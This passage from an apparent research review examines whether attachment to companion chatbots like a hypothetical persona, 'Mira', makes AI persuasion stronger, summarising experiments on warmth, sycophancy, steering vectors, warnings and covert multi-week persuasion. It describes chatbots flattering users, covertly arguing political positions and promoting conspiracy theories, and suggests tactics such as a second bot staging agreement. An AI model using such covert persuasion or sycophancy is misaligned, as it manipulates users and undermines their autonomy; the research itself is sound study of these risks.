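Moyer-Gusé proposed that viewers who feel close to a character raise fewer objections to what the character says. People also raise fewer objections to chatbots they have no feelings for. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to another participant, and others to an AI. A language model wrote the replies in both groups and always argued against the participant's first opinion.

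People who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Pilot studies suggested that they did so because arguing with an AI seemed pointless. Participants rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many explained that it can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed in advance.

So if Mira's users raise few objections to the congestion charge, affection isn't necessarily the reason. We would have evidence that it is only if they raised fewer objections than people talking to an unfamiliar chatbot. A bond might even make someone object more than a stranger would, because a user who has come to think of Mira as having its own opinions may find it worth arguing with.

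It isn't clear how widely Tomaino's finding applies. Chen and colleagues' first experiment also varied whether the chatbot identified itself as a human or an AI, and the difference in persuasion was 0.00 on the five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.03. The topics may explain why the results differ. People may defend their views on immigration against anyone, while few will argue for long about when to exercise. It's also possible that some of Chen and colleagues' participants didn't believe the chatbot when it claimed to be human.

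### Why trust measured afterwards can mislead

If attachment makes a chatbot more persuasive, trust is an obvious possible mediator, but a persuasive conversation can also create trust. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it. The standard GPT-4o produced similar effects in both directions.

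Participants also rated their trust in AI technologies on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. In the first experiment, trust rose by 0.52 points when the chatbot promoted the conspiracy theory and by 0.37 when it argued against it. People also found the chatbot that promoted the theory more collaborative and its arguments stronger. Costello and colleagues suggest that this may be because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so a chatbot that argued for them affirmed their judgement.

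The difference in trust is very small (0.09 standard deviations). It was statistically significant in the first experiment (p = .028) but not in the second (p = .078), where it was the same size. In an analysis that pools all four experiments, the reported difference is similar in size but in the opposite direction, which contradicts the paper's abstract. It would be unwise to rely on the comparison between the two groups. The rise in trust in both groups is more informative, but there was no comparison group without a conversation, so some of the rise could come from asking the same question twice.

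Suppose researchers find that the users who trust Mira most after the conversation also moved furthest towards supporting the charge. Their trust may have made them receptive to the argument, or finding the argument convincing may have led them to trust Mira.

Comparing only people who end up with equal trust doesn't solve this. Attachment might itself raise trust, in which case an unattached user might reach the same level only by finding the argument unusually impressive. Researchers would then be comparing ordinary attached users with the unattached users whom the argument impressed most. That comparison would be biased even if they had randomised who formed a relationship.

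Trust measured before a conversation can't be a result of it. Costello and colleagues estimated the gap between a person's belief after a conversation arguing for the theory and after one arguing against it. The gap was 5.4 points wider for people whose initial trust in AI was one standard deviation higher, or about 2.7 points more movement in each direction. Frequent users of AI were harder to move, with a gap 4.2 points narrower, which doesn't fit the expectation that familiarity alone makes people easier to persuade. The researchers didn't randomise trust or frequency of use, so neither result establishes a cause. The trust question was also about AI in general, so the trust result is weak evidence about relational trust in a particular persona.

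The same experiments suggest that an operator's choice of model could matter more than its users' attachment, because even a well-liked persona can't persuade people with arguments that the underlying model won't produce. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory even when told to promote it.

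### Strangers, single sessions and assigned topics

Nobody in these experiments had a history with the chatbot, so the results can't show whether attachment would have made it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge as a related limitation that the human persuaders in their comparison with experts were strangers too. They cite research on friends' texts about voting as evidence that messages within a relationship can be unusually effective. A chatbot that is more persuasive than an unfamiliar debater might still be less persuasive than a friend. A companion chatbot might have both a friend's advantage and an AI's speed. Experiments that make a chatbot warmer come closer to testing this combination.

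The researchers also paid people to take part, which solved most of the problem of getting them to hear the arguments in the first place. Mira's user can change the subject or close the app, but Mira can bring up the congestion charge again every week. Repetition might maintain an effect that otherwise fades within months, or it might irritate the user. Single-session studies can't show which, but longer trials can, including an eight-week field experiment in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views.

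Participants usually discussed a topic researchers assigned, and in the election experiments they knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Mira's user, who only wanted to complain about traffic, would have had no warning of an attempt to persuade them.

The baseline studies indicate roughly how large a test of relational amplification would need to be. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure the 0.4-point benefit of personalisation precisely only because tens of thousands of people took part. If attachment adds a similar amount, a trial with a few hundred users would almost certainly miss it. If it adds 3 or 4 points, as conversation did over a static message, a trial much smaller than theirs could detect it. An unfamiliar chatbot may also move people most of the way on some issues, leaving little room for attachment to add more. For example, someone whose support for the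 congestion charge reaches 90 out of 100 after talking to an unfamiliar chatbot can rise by only 10 more points.

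## Experiments that change a chatbot's warmth, agreement or apparent trustworthiness

Several research teams have kept a chatbot's arguments roughly constant while making its manner warmer, more personal or more agreeable. Warmth didn't reliably make chatbots more persuasive, and in the most direct test it seems to have made the chatbot less persuasive. Agreement had clearer effects. People felt understood by a chatbot that took their side, and they often preferred it to the alternatives. But a chatbot that agrees with people strengthens views they already hold, which is different from changing their minds.

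### The flood-barrier experiment

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK to decide on a budget for an invented city that was planning an automatic flood barrier. Experts had assessed the project's risks and recommended a budget to cover them, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant about the project and answered both questions again.

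The researchers gave the assistant a fixed set of counterarguments suggesting that the experts had exaggerated the risks. They told it not to recommend a decision or openly contradict the experts. The warm version opened by praising the participant's question and added emojis. The tailored version mentioned the participant's job, studies or hobbies and used analogies from them to explain its points. A third version did both and a fourth did neither. About 100 people used each version.

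| Assistant | Drop in confidence in the experts (points) | Approvers who switched to rejecting the budget | Words per answer | Reading ease (higher is easier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 | 60% | 98 | 26 |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54% | 119 | 40 |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 | 58% | 98 | 34 |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56% | 119 | 44 |

The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Yazan and colleagues estimate that warmth alone shrank this drop by 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.3) and tailoring alone by 7.6 points (1.0 to 14.2). Each estimate is about two-thirds of the drop, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

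Warmth and tailoring together reduced persuasion much less than either did alone. If their effects had added up, the warm, tailored assistant would have been about 15 points less persuasive than the plain one. It was only 3.6 points less persuasive, which could easily be chance. The difference between those figures, 11.7 points, is the interaction (2.3 to 21.1). A researcher who varied only warmth could therefore have found that it hurt persuasion or slightly helped, depending on whether the chatbot also mentioned people's hobbies.

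Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references suit a warm assistant but seem out of place from a neutral one, and that emojis may make an assistant look incompetent in a discussion of flood budgets. They tested neither idea. Their sample was also a little small for the effects they report. It gave them an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.24 in standardised units, and they found one of 0.20. Significant results from underpowered studies tend to be overestimates, so a repeat would probably find a smaller penalty for warmth.

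The assistant's manner made no detectable difference to people's decisions. Among the 291 people who first approved the budget, the estimated chance of switching to rejection was between 54% and 59% for every version of the assistant, though each estimate is uncertain by about 11 points either way. Overall, 57% of this group rejected the budget after the conversation, while 9.5% of the 116 people who first rejected it went on to approve it. A yes-or-no answer can miss small effects, because a change of a few points in confidence may not be enough to change it.

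Trust didn't explain the results either. After the decision, participants rated their "emotional trust", which meant feeling secure, comfortable and content about relying on the assistant. They also rated their "competent trust" by answering three questions, which were about honesty, integrity and unbiased information rather than competence. Neither scale included a question about whether the assistant cared about the participant, so neither quite measures relational trust.

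To test for mediation, the researchers estimated how much of each cue's effect came through trust. In standardised units, this part of the effect was −0.007 for warmth and −0.006 for tailoring, compared with total effects of about −0.16 and −0.15. It was so small because neither cue had changed trust. People who rated the assistant as more honest had moved 3.5 points further from the experts for each extra point on the seven-point trust scale, but they may have rated it as honest because it had convinced them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether trust helps a chatbot persuade.

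### The same arguments in different words

All four assistants drew on the same counterarguments, but tailored answers were 21 words longer, and both warmth and tailoring made the answers easier to read. Yazan and colleagues therefore added length and readability to their statistical model, which hardly changed the interaction between warmth and tailoring. But with readability held constant, the penalty for warmth alone shrank by about a third and the penalty for tailoring alone by about two-thirds, and neither was still distinguishable from zero. With length also held constant, the penalty for tailoring disappeared.

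The evidence that the wording caused the penalties is weak. Neither length nor readability predicted persuasion in these models, and neither was significantly related to it among people who used the same version. The data also contain few of the comparisons that the adjustment needs. Tailored neutral answers averaged 40 on the readability scale and plain ones 26, and almost nobody with the plain assistant got answers as easy to read as a typical tailored one. The model therefore has to extrapolate how persuasive plain answers would have been if they were that easy to read, and it cannot separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of easier text.

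"Identical arguments" therefore means an identical list of points, though the analogies, length and difficulty can vary. This is a problem for any test of relational amplification, because a warm persona will nearly always put things differently. Suppose an unfamiliar chatbot says a congestion charge would cut journey times by a tenth, while Mira says it would get her user home before the children's bedtime. A researcher might count both as the journey-time argument, but Mira has added a reason that applies to her user in particular. An unfamiliar chatbot could have used that reason just as well if somebody had told it about the children.

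Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, varied an AI's style and its arguments separately. They asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then rank them again. The AI matched its style to the personality of half the participants, for example by using exclamation marks with extraverts. It also tied its arguments to the job, age, income and values of half the participants, selected independently of the style condition. It used the same market data and six-step sequence of argument with everyone.

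With personal reasons, 59% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35% without them, and participants moved further towards the AI's ranking. Matching the style had no reliable effect. With matching, 53% changed their ranking, compared with 41% without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested, and the changes weren't more often in the AI's direction. Personal reasons didn't change people's ratings of the AI's trustworthiness, likeability or intelligence, so they seem to have persuaded people without making them fonder of it.

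Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each stock. The gap between their ratings of the AI's favourite and least favourite stocks widened by 27.6 points with personal reasons and 27.4 points without them. Personal reasons may therefore have only reordered options that people considered nearly equal, without making people much keener on any of them.

Tailoring helped the AI in this experiment and hurt it in the flood-barrier one, at least when the assistant was neutral. A likely explanation is that a person's age and income affect which stock suits them, while their hobby has nothing to do with the cost of flood defences. Yazan and colleagues suggest that irrelevant analogies may have diluted the counterarguments. If so, what Mira knows about her user would help most when it is relevant to the decision, and the advantage would come from information rather than attachment.

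### Personalities, small talk and a friendly tone

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, had 360 people chat for three minutes with a chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. They created eight personalities by making the chatbot optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate. Donations did not differ significantly between the personalities (p = .07). If anything, people gave slightly more to pessimistic chatbots, even though they rated these chatbots as less trustworthy and less competent.

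Participants who felt closer to the chatbot donated more. They showed how close they felt by picking one of seven pictures of two circles, ordered from least to most overlap. Each step towards more overlap was associated with an extra €1.00 donated. This is consistent with amplification, but the giving may instead have produced the closeness, because participants rated their closeness after donating.

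Genç and colleagues also measured perceived benevolence, which is closer to relational trust than anything in the flood-barrier experiment. Perceived benevolence did not predict donations after they controlled for general trust and perceived competence. However, their experiment is a poor test of a chatbot's manner, because they told each chatbot to invent statistics or stories to suit its personality. The pessimistic chatbots talked about loss and death, and the optimistic ones talked about success.

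Small talk had a clearer effect in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), though the chatbot that made the small talk wasn't the one doing the persuading. One chatbot argued for healthier eating to 480 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. For most of them, a second chatbot, Yuu, joined the conversation and began by raising doubts. Yuu was persuaded halfway through for some participants and never persuaded for others. Some also had a friendly five-turn chat with Yuu beforehand, in which it expressed sympathy and talked about itself.

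When Yuu came to agree with the persuader, people who had chatted with Yuu first changed their attitudes by 0.43 points more on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. This is one of the few results in which a little rapport increased an AI's influence. But they moved only about 0.27 points more than people who talked to the persuader alone, which is the comparison that matters most to an operator, and that difference wasn't significant. When Yuu stayed unconvinced, the persuader was less effective than it was alone.

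Sasaki and Inaba also made the chat about whichever of exercise, sleep or cleaning the participant had rated as their worst habit, so it may have put people in the mood for self-improvement before the persuader mentioned food. A purely social chat, about films for example, would have been a better test. Still, the experiment suggests a tactic that one-to-one studies miss. Another chatbot could argue for the congestion charge, and Mira could gradually agree with it without having to make the case.

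Oleksa's *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, is useful mainly as an example of how such an experiment can fail. Its 108 participants judged four moral dilemmas, received advice from a neutral chatbot, a warm one or one that talked about what "we" should do, and could then revise their judgements. On average they moved 19% of the way towards the neutral chatbot's advice, 26% towards the warm one's and 14% towards that of the one that said "we", but these differences could easily be due to chance. Participants also didn't notice the manipulation, and rated the warm chatbot as slightly less warm than the neutral one.

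People typically sent the warm chatbot three messages per dilemma and the others only one, so warmth seems to have increased exposure to the chatbot without detectably increasing acceptance of its advice. Participants who started out unsure of their judgement did follow the warm chatbot more than the neutral one, but that was one of about sixteen such comparisons, and Oleksa treats it as an idea for a future study. In an earlier trial run, when the chatbot did not change its position, people called it stubborn, and in about a quarter of cases they moved away from its advice.

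### Agreement and the trust it creates

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of merit, often accompanies warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), cited by Yazan and colleagues, found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. An experiment that compares a warm-trained model with an ordinary one may therefore change what the chatbot says as well as how it says it. Oleksa tried to avoid this by telling the warm chatbot that it could be caring and still disagree.

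Agreement seems to raise trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot. When the chatbot took their side, they trusted it more and rated it more highly than one that didn't, and they were less willing to make up with the other person.

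In a three-week study reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that questioned their views, or no chatbot. The people with chatbots had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship, in which the user was often leaning towards an unwise choice.

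People felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the others, and the feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. Its users also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. By the end they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends or family, and the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) than among users of the neutral chatbot. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives, though they spent just as much time with other people.

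The advice mostly endorsed what the user already had in mind, so people could intend to follow it without changing their opinion, and that intention doesn't show that the chatbot gained influence. The sycophantic chatbot left people no more certain of their views than the neutral one did. It left them more certain than the challenging one, which made people feel less understood. Feeling understood and changing one's mind therefore didn't go together here, and the challenging chatbot may have been the one that made people reconsider.

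Reinforcing a view and changing it both affect attitudes, but they need separate tests. Suppose Mira's user rates the congestion charge at 30 out of 100. If Mira agrees that the charge is unfair and the user's rating falls to 25, Mira has reinforced her view without giving her a reason to argue back. To make her a supporter, Mira would have to contradict her, giving up the agreement that made her feel understood. Across all the app's users, agreement would make supporters keener and opponents more hostile, and average support might not change. Sycophancy is therefore a poor way for an operator to get everybody to back the charge, unless the trust it creates carries over to claims that users don't already accept.

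These experiments don't show whether the trust a chatbot gains by agreeing with users helps it persuade them of something new, which is the question that matters most for relational amplification. In the three-week trial, the sycophantic chatbot never argued for anything its users didn't already believe. Trust built this way could help or hinder persuasion. When a friend who usually takes our side tells us we're wrong, we may assume they have a good reason. But someone who valued a chatbot because it always agreed might lose interest once it stopped.

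Agreement could still increase how much people use a chatbot. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. An operator could use agreement to keep people talking and ordinary arguments to persuade them.

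### Why one warning worked and another didn't

If trust makes a chatbot more influential, lowering trust should reduce its influence. Two sets of experiments that used warnings seem to give conflicting results on this.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, studied 3,208 Americans who talked about politics with a chatbot set up to change their views. Some first read a short warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side of an issue. Without the warning, people's answers moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 in the chatbot's direction. The warning cut this movement by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The average reduction in points was only about 2, partly because views moved far more on some topics than on others. Also telling people which side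 the chatbot would argue for made no detectable further difference.

The true reduction in persuasion may be larger than 48%. The chatbot nearly always argued against people's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time even if nobody argues with them. Some of the 8.4 points is probably this drift, which a warning could not prevent.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested labels on a chatbot that always took the user's side. Their 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives with the chatbot, under one of four banners. One banner was blank, one said that the chatbot was an AI, and one warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong. The fourth gave the same warning and added that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being. Saying that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. The two warnings lowered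 trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people less keen to use it again. But they didn't reliably make people less convinced that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends.

The contrast within this experiment is less sharp than its title suggests. The stronger banners reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not far below some of the reductions in trust. Only the reductions in trust were statistically significant, but the two sets of estimates overlap heavily. If each standard deviation of trust were worth half a standard deviation of feeling in the right, a fall in trust of 0.18 would lower that feeling by 0.09, about what the researchers observed. They had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, and the confidence intervals for both banners include effects slightly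 larger than that. The banners may have had a small effect that the experiment could not confirm.

Even so, a small effect is much less than a halving of persuasion. One possible reason for the gap is that one chatbot argued against people's views and the other agreed with them. People who hear a case against their own view usually have objections ready, and a warning gives them a reason to use them, whereas people who are told they were right in a quarrel have little wish to argue. The topic seems less likely to explain the gap, because Ibrahim and colleagues cite work by Marvel and Ju (2026) in which warnings also failed to stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident about politics.

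The two warnings also targeted different things. Orchinik and Rand's warning was about motive, and it worked without significantly lowering people's trust in generative AI in general. It may have made them more suspicious of the upcoming conversation. The sycophancy labels did lower trust, but people felt just as understood, validated and cared for by the chatbot. If agreement influences people through those feelings, a label that changes only their considered opinion of the chatbot won't reduce that influence. Flattery between people can also work this way, even when the person being flattered recognises it as insincere.

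The second finding is more worrying for Mira's user, who might accept that chatbots can manipulate people and still believe that Mira wouldn't. Orchinik and Rand's result gives a benchmark for testing this, because their warning removed about half of the chatbot's influence on people who had no bond with it. If the same warning removed much less of Mira's influence, attachment would be making her user less suspicious of the message.

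### What a short conversation leaves out

These experiments are too short to test the effect of an established relationship. Chats lasted three minutes in Genç and colleagues' experiment and at most ten in Rahman and colleagues', and half of the flood-barrier participants finished the whole study, including questionnaires, in about 12 minutes. At most, the experiments vary signals that might start a bond, such as praise, sympathy or a personal reference.

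In the flood-barrier experiment, the warm assistants scored almost a full point higher on a seven-point scale of warmth, but average trust in them was slightly lower, by about a tenth of a point at most. Null results from manipulations this weak are good evidence that an operator can't make a chatbot much more persuasive by giving it a friendlier tone, but they provide little evidence about the effect of attachment.

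Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week sycophancy trial was long enough that attachment could develop, and participants felt increasingly understood. But the chatbots had no memory, and the researchers measured where participants would turn for advice, not how attached they were to the chatbot.

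## Trials in which people use a chatbot for weeks

People can hardly become attached to a chatbot in ten minutes, so a trial that lasts for weeks is a fairer test of whether attachment makes a chatbot more persuasive. In one trial, a chatbot that encouraged users to bond with it made them modestly more attached over a month. In another, a chatbot that inserted political arguments into ordinary use for eight weeks hardly changed people's views. None of the recent trials has reported whether the people who became more attached were also easier to persuade, although one collected the data.

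### How to set the strength of relationship-seeking

Kirk and colleagues, who work mainly at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot invited a bond while changing as little else as possible. They used a steering vector, which acts on the model's internal calculations, because users can undo an instruction to be friendly or formal by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

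A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. If *h* is the activations, *v* the vector and λ (lambda) its strength, the next layer receives

*h* + λ*v*

instead of *h*. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive λ pushes it towards relationship-seeking, and a negative λ pushes it away.

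To find *v*, the researchers had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and the other impersonal. The relationship-seeking replies used humour, simulated emotion, self-disclosure or claims of lived experience. They then adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and the impersonal ones less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. The version they chose acts on layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta.

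Steering was much harder to undo than written instructions. When simulated users asked partway through a conversation for a close friend, or for something more like a tool, the steered model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models following written instructions moved by about 4 points. The unsteered Llama was also easy to redirect, so the main analysis leaves out λ = 0 and compares the positive doses with the negative ones. Its results therefore compare a warm chatbot with a deliberately cold one, and the difference is probably larger than it would be with an ordinary chatbot.

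At the doses used in the trials, the model's scores on most of 12 standard tests stayed within 2% to 5% of normal, but the vector had the side effect of making the model more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score rose steadily with the dose, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trials stopped at −1 and 1, where the gap was presumably smaller, but their warmer chatbots would still have been more inclined to agree with people. Since agreement makes people feel understood, some of the effects of "relationship-seeking" may be effects of agreement.

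### Two trials, one month long and one session long

The 2,028 British adults in the survey of companionship use had signed up for the main trial, and 1,996 of them later had at least one conversation. They talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 were still taking part at the end. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned about 400 people to each of five doses (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1).

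They also randomised the topic and the chatbot's memory. Half the participants chose from a menu of emotional and personal topics, and the other half from a menu of UK policy debates. Half the chatbots received summaries of earlier conversations and instructions to use them, while the rest started afresh every day. Five doses, two kinds of topic and two memory settings make 20 combinations, with about 100 people in each. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of a warm manner separately from the effect of talking about one's feelings.

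A second trial gave 1,506 other people the same range of chatbots for a single session, then questioned them again after a month without contact. Both trials recruited from the same pool, but participants weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparing doses within either trial gives stronger evidence than comparing the two trials.

### Attachment rose while enjoyment faded

Participants rated the chatbot's appeal after every conversation and their attachment to it every Friday, on scales from 0 to 100. The figures below are the differences between people who used relationship-seeking chatbots and people who used relationship-avoiding ones.

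| What people rated | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.3 |
| How engaging it was | +7.4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
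| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |

The largest of these effects was the shift towards seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool, although the average participant still saw it as more of a tool. The chatbots' helpfulness barely differed. If people judge a chatbot's competence partly by how helpful it is, relationship-seeking probably did little to increase their trust in its competence. That would be useful in a persuasion study, because any extra influence would be more likely to come from the bond.

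Kirk and colleagues measured attachment mainly by separation distress, which is their term for sadness at the end of the week's conversations. It rose by about 2 points a week across all the chatbots and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking ones, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Over the same month, people's sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. The relationship-seeking chatbots' lead in being engaging also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

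The researchers describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. They classify 23% of participants as following this pattern, counting even slight rises in wanting and falls in liking. They estimate that for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot, one more would follow the pattern than if all 11 had discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one. Using a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

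Liking and wanting should affect persuasion differently over time. If people accept Mira's arguments because they enjoy talking to it, its advantage over an unfamiliar chatbot should be greatest in the first few days and then shrink, but if they accept them because they are attached, the advantage should grow over the month. A single-session experiment would overstate the long-run effect of liking and miss the effect of attachment.

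Reliance seems the measure closest to influence, because one of its two questions was whether people had used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week. The topic affected reliance far more than the chatbot's manner did. People who discussed emotional and personal matters scored 8.6 points higher than people who debated policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. But a conversation about a difficult boss offers more advice to act on than a debate about rail policy, so the gap may reflect what the conversations contained rather than how much influence the chatbot had.

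At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. 44% said goodbye, and their average separation distress was 66, compared with 36 among those who left. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. The rate of goodbyes didn't differ reliably between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots overall, partly because a surprising number of people said goodbye to the coldest one. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 16% felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other levels of relationship-seeking.

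Memory made surprisingly little difference. People noticed it, rating the chatbot's recall of earlier conversations at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without, and it made the AI seem slightly more like a friend (by 3 points). Most of its other effects were too small to detect. Relationship-seeking chatbots seemed to remember more even when they had no memory, perhaps because a friendly manner suggests familiarity. Memory's effects may have been small because a month of short, paid conversations gave the chatbots little worth remembering compared with what Mira's user has confided since the spring.

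Average scores for separation distress, reliance and feeling understood were all between 42 and 50 out of 100, so the typical participant was close to neutral about whether the end of the week's conversations was sad. Some were surely much more attached, but the trial mostly compared people who were mildly attached with people who were slightly less so.

### The strongest dose wasn't the most effective

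Attachment was highest with the moderately relationship-seeking chatbot (λ = 0.5) and lower at λ = 1. The same was true of engagement, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues suggest that too much emotional display from a machine may put people off, much as robots that look almost human make people uncomfortable (the "uncanny valley").

Making a persona as affectionate as possible may therefore produce less attachment than making it moderately affectionate. If an experiment with a maximally affectionate persona found no extra persuasion, the reason could be that the persona was too affectionate to produce much attachment.

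To see where real products fall on this range, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, score how relationship-seeking the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 were. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median model from 2025 matched a λ of 0.28, a little over halfway from the unsteered Llama to the dose that produced the most attachment. In the researchers' own tests, raising λ by one unit raised the score by about 2.4 points, so the median model was roughly half a point below that dose. If the trend had continued, the typical model would have closed the gap in around six months, reaching that dose some time in 2026. This extrapolation is rough, and companies can change a model's manner in a single update.

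### Belief that AI is conscious

The clearest change of belief in the trial was about AI itself. After a month, people with relationship-seeking chatbots scored 11.0 points higher than people with relationship-avoiding ones on how conscious AI *seemed* to them. They also scored 4.9 points higher on belief that AI really is conscious, a measure that combined a direct question about consciousness with questions about emotions, self-awareness, pleasure and pain. Most participants still thought AI wasn't truly conscious.

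In the single-session trial, the same belief differed by only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated interaction before they generalise from one chatbot to AI as a whole. That may be right, but the two trials also measured the belief at different times. People in the month-long trial answered at the end of their last session, while the others answered after a month without the chatbot. A single session might have changed people's beliefs temporarily. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of a political conversation's effect remained after a month. If one session had raised belief in AI consciousness by 4.9 points and the effect had faded at that rate, about 2 points would have remained, which a trial of this size might not have detected.

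The researchers also asked about consciousness only after the conversations. Random assignment means the chatbots caused the 4.9-point difference, but without an earlier measurement we can't tell whether the warm ones raised the belief, the cold ones lowered it, or both.

Attachment may not have caused this change. The training examples for relationship-seeking included simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, so the warm chatbots would have talked as though they had an inner life. Someone who hears about a chatbot's feelings every day may conclude that AI has feelings without being attached to the chatbot. Attachment fell as the dose rose from λ = 0.5 to λ = 1, but belief that AI is conscious kept rising linearly. If attachment had produced the belief, the belief should have fallen too. Claims of experience, however, presumably became more frequent with every increase in dose.

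Memory made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious but hardly affected attachment. The memory summaries included details the chatbot had given about its own identity, which would have helped it describe itself consistently from one day to the next.

Neither clue is conclusive. How conscious AI *seemed* followed a curve rather than a straight line, and a persona that seems conscious may also be easier to become attached to, so the belief could have come before the attachment. A better test would use a chatbot that was just as warm but plainly said it had no experiences. The people with warm chatbots heard different claims from the people with cold ones, so the result isn't evidence of relational amplification. But it suggests that an operator can change what users believe about AI through a persona's small talk, without making an argument.

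### The policy attitudes that Kirk and colleagues measured

The trial also tested ordinary political persuasion. About a thousand people spent the month discussing UK policy, and in each conversation the chatbot argued for the proposal being discussed. Before and after, they rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how much they supported the proposal and how informed they felt. Every participant also had weekly conversations about a moral dilemma, donating part of a £5 bonus to charity, and staying in the study.

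A test of relational amplification needs these measurements. With them, the researchers could check whether policy support moved further with a relationship-seeking chatbot than with a relationship-avoiding one, and whether the gap widened as attachment grew. But the main paper has no results on policy support. Kirk and colleagues say the analyses of influence will appear in a separate paper.

Those results will be hard to interpret because a steered model writes its own arguments, so people with relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots didn't read the same case for a policy. The relationship-seeking chatbots' sycophancy could also have made them less persuasive. For example, if someone objects that a congestion charge would hurt people on low wages, a relationship-avoiding chatbot would probably answer the objection, while a relationship-seeking one might agree and drop the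 subject. Attachment could then increase persuasion while weaker arguments reduced it, and the average might show no difference.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion over an even longer period but didn't vary users' relationship with the chatbot. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second and third had an unmodified chatbot, and the third then had a single conversation that openly tried to persuade them.

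Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to shifting the share of people who choose one option on a two-option question by 1 and 21 percentage points.

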